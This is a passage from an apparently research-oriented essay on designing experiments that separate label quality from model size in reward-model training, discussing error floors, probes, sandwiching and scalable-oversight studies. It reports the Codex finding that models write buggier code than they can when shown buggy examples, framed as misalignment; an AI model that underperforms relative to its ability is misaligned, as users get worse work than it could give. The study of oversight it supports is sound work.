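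If the floor is 12% with crowd labels and 3% with expert labels, then under the formula, 9 points of error come from the crowd's labels, and neither a larger model nor more crowd labels would remove them. Independent noise should mostly raise $B$ rather than the floor, because it averages out with more labels. If both label types have the same floor, the remaining error has a shared cause, which could be a weakness of the model family or the training method, a mistake that crowd and experts both make, or errors in the test.

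The floors can differ even when label type and model size do not interact. If only the floor changed with label type, expert labels would reduce every model's error by the same number of points. In the invented scores for the four models, a larger model removes 4 points of error with crowd labels and 16 with expert labels, so $A$ or $a$ also has to differ between label types. The formula also assumes that a larger model gains no more from each extra label than a small one does. If the fit is consistently wrong for large models with many labels, the researcher should add a term that depends on both $N$ and $D$.

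A floor is hard to distinguish from a slow decline. This table shows two invented curves, one with a floor of 15% and one with no floor.

| Labels | Error with a 15% floor | Error with no floor |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30.0% | 29.7% |
| 2,000 | 27.2% | 27.3% |
| 4,000 | 24.9% | 25.1% |
| 8,000 | 23.0% | 23.1% |
| 16,000 | 21.5% | 21.3% |
| 1 million | 16.9% | 13.0% |
| 1 billion | 15.2% | 5.7% |

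Up to 16,000 labels, the curves are never more than 0.3 points apart. With 1,000 test pairs, chance typically shifts each score by about 1.4 points, so no experiment of that size could distinguish the curves. Yet only one of them implies that crowd labels can eventually bring the error below 15%. Even in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, where the largest dataset was 500 times the size of the smallest, two formulas without a floor fitted the smallest model's results almost equally well.

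Comparing crowd and expert labels directly is often more useful than getting a better learning curve. Once the error has nearly stopped falling, the researcher can train one copy of the model on 1,000 more pairs with crowd labels and another copy on the same pairs with expert labels. If only the copy trained on expert labels improves, the crowd's labels were limiting the model, whether or not its error would eventually have stopped falling.

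### What each view predicts

The scores show whether a change helps, and other tests can help explain why. The table lists what each view predicts for the main comparisons and four such tests.

| Test | If the supervision signal is the limit | If the model is the limit | If the two interact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better labels, same model | Large gain at every size | Little gain at any size | Gain depends on the model's size |
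| Larger model, same labels | Little gain | Large gain with any labels | Gain depends on the labels, and may be a loss |
| Error floor for each label type | Lower with better labels | Much the same for all labels | The effect of size also changes with the labels |
| Majority of repeated labels | Gain if labels are noisy, none if judges share errors | Little gain | Gain depends on whether the model copies noise |
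| Probing, prompting or light fine-tuning | Often recovers the right answer | Rarely recovers it | Recovers it in some models only |
| The Codex criterion | Many errors meet it | Few errors meet it | The share changes with the model's size |
| Sandwiching | Help for non-experts improves the trained model | Help improves the labels but not the model | Only some models benefit |

To measure label noise, the researcher has five judges label the same few hundred pairs and asks them to repeat some a week later. The hidden tests then show how often a single judge and the majority are wrong. With enough pairs, a model averages out independent errors by itself, so training on majority labels may not improve it even if single labels are very noisy. The comparison between majority and single labels therefore has to include small datasets. It should also compare five labels on each of 4,000 pairs with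 one label on each of 20,000, since both require the same amount of work.

### Looking for an answer that the model does not give

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's internal state as input. The researcher records that state as the model processes each pair of programs and uses gold labels to train the probe to predict which program works. The researcher then tests the probe on new pairs that the model gets wrong. If the probe usually picks the right program, the model's internal state contains information that its answers do not reflect.

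The probe could also have learned the task from its own training labels, with the model supplying little more than a description of the text. A useful control is to train the same probe on an untrained network with the same architecture. If it does equally well there, the result is not evidence of what the model learned in pretraining. A failed probe is only weak evidence that the model lacks the information, because the information may be present in a form that a simple classifier cannot detect.

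Prompting is the quickest test, but it can badly underestimate what a model is able to do. On the common-sense questions, Mallen and Belrose found that Llama-3 8B was right only 58% of the time when they put examples in its prompt and did no training, compared with 50% for guessing. Fine-tuning the same model on no more than about 650 weak labels raised its accuracy to 75%, and with a few thousand high-quality labels it reached 88%.

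The opposite worry with fine-tuning is that it taught the model the answers instead of drawing out what the model already knew. Mallen and Belrose argue that it mostly drew out existing knowledge, because a few dozen or a few hundred examples often improved the model's answers to new questions on unrelated subjects. A few chemistry questions, for example, are unlikely to teach a model history. The argument is weaker for a skill that applies across questions, such as checking a loop in a program, because the examples might teach the skill itself.

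Another experiment used gold labels on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects. Between 256 and 1,024 examples brought out most of what Llama-3 70B knew, but did not reliably do so for Llama-3 8B. The smaller model may have known less, or it may have needed more examples. To separate these explanations, the researcher has to keep adding examples and trying other methods until the score stops rising. Even then, the researcher can only say that nobody has found a way to get the answer out of the model.

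### The Codex criterion

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced OpenAI's early code-writing model Codex, gives a test for errors that do not come from a lack of ability. A model that produces B when the user would prefer A counts as misaligned if it can produce A and can tell situations where the user wants A from those where the user wants B.

The paper accepts several kinds of evidence that a model is capable of something. A better prompt, direct changes to the model's internals, or fine-tuning on far less data than pretraining used may bring out the ability, or the model may be able to do another task that requires it. The limit on fine-tuning is loose, because pretraining uses so much text that a developer could teach a model a new skill and stay under it. A stricter standard is better here, such as fine-tuning on a few hundred examples and testing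 on unrelated problems.

In the paper's experiment, the prompt contained three solved programming problems followed by a new one to solve. Models wrote worse programs when the three solutions contained subtle bugs than when they were correct, and the gap grew with model size. Telling the models to write correct code even if the earlier code had bugs helped only a little. The larger models could evidently write better programs than they did with buggy examples, so adding weights alone would not have fixed this.

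The experiment tested only the first half of the criterion. The paper assumes, plausibly but without testing it, that a little fine-tuning would teach Codex to recognise the instruction. Buggy examples might also confuse a model trained on little such code, though the paper describes this as unlikely because public code contains many similar bugs.

*More detailed proposal for measuring alignment of current models* suggests a way to test whether a model can recognise its own failures. People label whether each output does what the user intended, and the researcher fine-tunes the model on a small set of these labels. The model then classifies its own outputs, and the researcher measures how often it classifies them as failures.

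Suppose a model fails 300 problems out of 1,000 and, after this fine-tuning, rejects 180 of the failed programs and 20 of the working ones. Rejecting 200 programs at random would catch only about 60 failures, so the model can recognise many of its own failures. If it also solves 100 of the 180 within a few more attempts, a third of its failures meet both halves of the criterion.

This would rule out a lack of ability as the cause of those 100 failures, but it would not show that human labels caused them. Codex copied bugs because its training objective taught it to continue code in the style of its training text. To attribute the failures to the labels, the researcher still has to show that better labels remove them. The criterion can also mislead when users want several things at once. A model that writes a slightly buggy program instead of a correct but unreadable one may have balanced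 the user's wishes badly, or it may have been unable to write a program that was both correct and readable.

### Sandwiching

Sandwiching tests whether help can make non-experts supervise a model as well as experts would. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) bases it on Ajeya Cotra's 2021 proposal. The researcher chooses a task that the model does better than the non-experts but worse than the experts. The non-experts then try to get the model to do the task well, using any help except from the experts or their writings. Once the non-experts are satisfied, the experts judge the result and compare it with a model trained under their own supervision.

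In the experiment with novices and engineers, labels from novices working with an assistant are a fifth label type. If the large model scores 83 with these labels, compared with 74 with labels from unassisted novices and 88 with labels from experts, the assistant has closed 9 points of the 14-point gap. This is the PGR calculation applied to people. All the models must learn from labels made with the same assistant. If larger models got larger assistants, label quality would change with model size, and the researcher could not separate the effects of the two.

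Bowman and colleagues tried a simpler version, in which people answered multiple-choice questions while chatting with a 52-billion-parameter model. One task used MMLU questions, and the other used questions about long stories, with a five-minute limit.

| | Exam questions (MMLU) | Timed story questions (QuALITY) |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
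| Person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

Chatting with the model closed 55% of the gap between unassisted people and experts on the exam questions and 63% on the stories. However, each task began with only five participants, and the researchers dropped one from each because the two scored too high alone (84% and 89%) to count as non-experts. Excluding them made it harder to observe cases where the help failed. Participants also saw the correct answer after every question, so they could learn which ways of using the model worked. People supervising a model on questions that nobody can answer would not get this feedback. On the exam questions where the group's combined answer had the highest confidence, it was right only 81% of the time.

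Later results are less encouraging. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies that gave people extra help. One presented opposing arguments, and in the other the model guided people's research. Neither kind of help worked better overall than letting people consult a model freely. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) cites a review that found people struggle to add anything when the AI alone is better than they are. As models overtake experts on more tasks, researchers will also have fewer tasks on which experts can still judge the result. They can partly get around this by withholding information from the non-experts, as the time limit on the stories did.

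Bowman and colleagues never trained a model on the assisted answers, so these figures measure only the people's performance, as in the studies of critiques and debate.

### What could spoil the result

A gold model can stand in for the hidden tests, but its errors distort scores just as errors in test labels do. Errors it shares with the reward models are the bigger danger. More capable models tend to make more similar mistakes, so a larger reward model could look better only because it shares more of the gold model's errors. People can check for this with little effort by examining only the pairs on which two reward models disagree, since the other pairs cannot affect the comparison.

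Contaminated tests cause a similar problem. If the pretraining text contained the test questions, a large model may remember more of the answers than a small one, and the researcher would mistake this for better use of the labels. The best protection is to test on problems written after the pretraining text was collected. Researchers can also contaminate a test by checking their methods against it too often. Burns and colleagues scored their methods against correct answers many times during development, but kept their largest model and about half of their language tasks out of that process.

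Some questions have a correct answer that no single expert knows. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) assigns each possible answer to a specialist who can say whether it is wrong. If there are four options and the researcher sends each question to one of the four specialists at random, an option that a specialist rules out is equally likely to be any of the three wrong ones. A model that answered wrongly will therefore have chosen the ruled-out option a third of the time. If the model's answer matches the ruled-out option on 8% of these questions, its error rate is about 24%. The researcher can therefore score the model without anyone knowing the full answer, though multiplying by three also triples the random error.

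Other questions have no agreed answer. If novices prefer long explanations and engineers prefer short ones, neither group is necessarily wrong. A model trained on the engineers' labels would win if engineers scored it and might lose if novices did. The researcher should report the two groups' scores separately, without calling either set of labels better.

Sometimes the target is what a particular user wants. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) adapts sandwiching to users who want software but cannot fully describe it or check the result. The model writes a requirements document with the user, and an expert who did not help write it evaluates it. The expert may understand software far better than the user, but only the user can say whether the document describes what they wanted.

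### Which parts of the design exist

Published studies have covered a good deal of this design, mostly with labels made by models.

| Study | What it varied | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Size of the reward model and number of labels | Human labels, systematic errors |
| Burns and colleagues | Size of the student and of the weak supervisor, plus gold labels | People as the weak supervisors |
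| Mallen and Belrose | Three models, weak and gold labels, many label counts | Human judges of differing skill, one training method for all three models |
| *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* | Three model sizes and many label counts, with random label noise for the two smaller sizes | Noisy labels for the largest size, shared errors, human labels |
| Wang and colleagues (the forum votes) | Model size, number of votes and two smaller preference datasets | Datasets that differ only in label quality |
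| Bowman and colleagues | People with and without help, compared with estimates for experts | A model trained on their answers |

Mallen and Belrose come closest to crossing all three factors. Larger models needed fewer high-quality labels, so for a given budget a smaller model gained more from a large number of weak ones. This is an interaction between model size and label quality, but the evidence at the top of the size range is poor. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% on MMLU with only ten examples, the fewest that OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepted. But it had already received other training after pretraining, and the researchers could not use the same method through the service as they had for the two Llama models, so its advantage may have had little to do with size.

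*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* has better controls. For each of the two smaller sizes, the clean and noisy runs started from the same weights and used the same comparisons in the same order. But the noise was random, so the study cannot show how a larger model responds to mistakes that judges share.

None of these studies trained models of several sizes on both ordinary and expert human judgements of the same answers, then scored the models against a target that neither group of judges had defined. A researcher could start with just the smallest and largest models and the two sets of labels. Training each model on each set three times would take twelve runs, and most of the cost would be the engineers' time.
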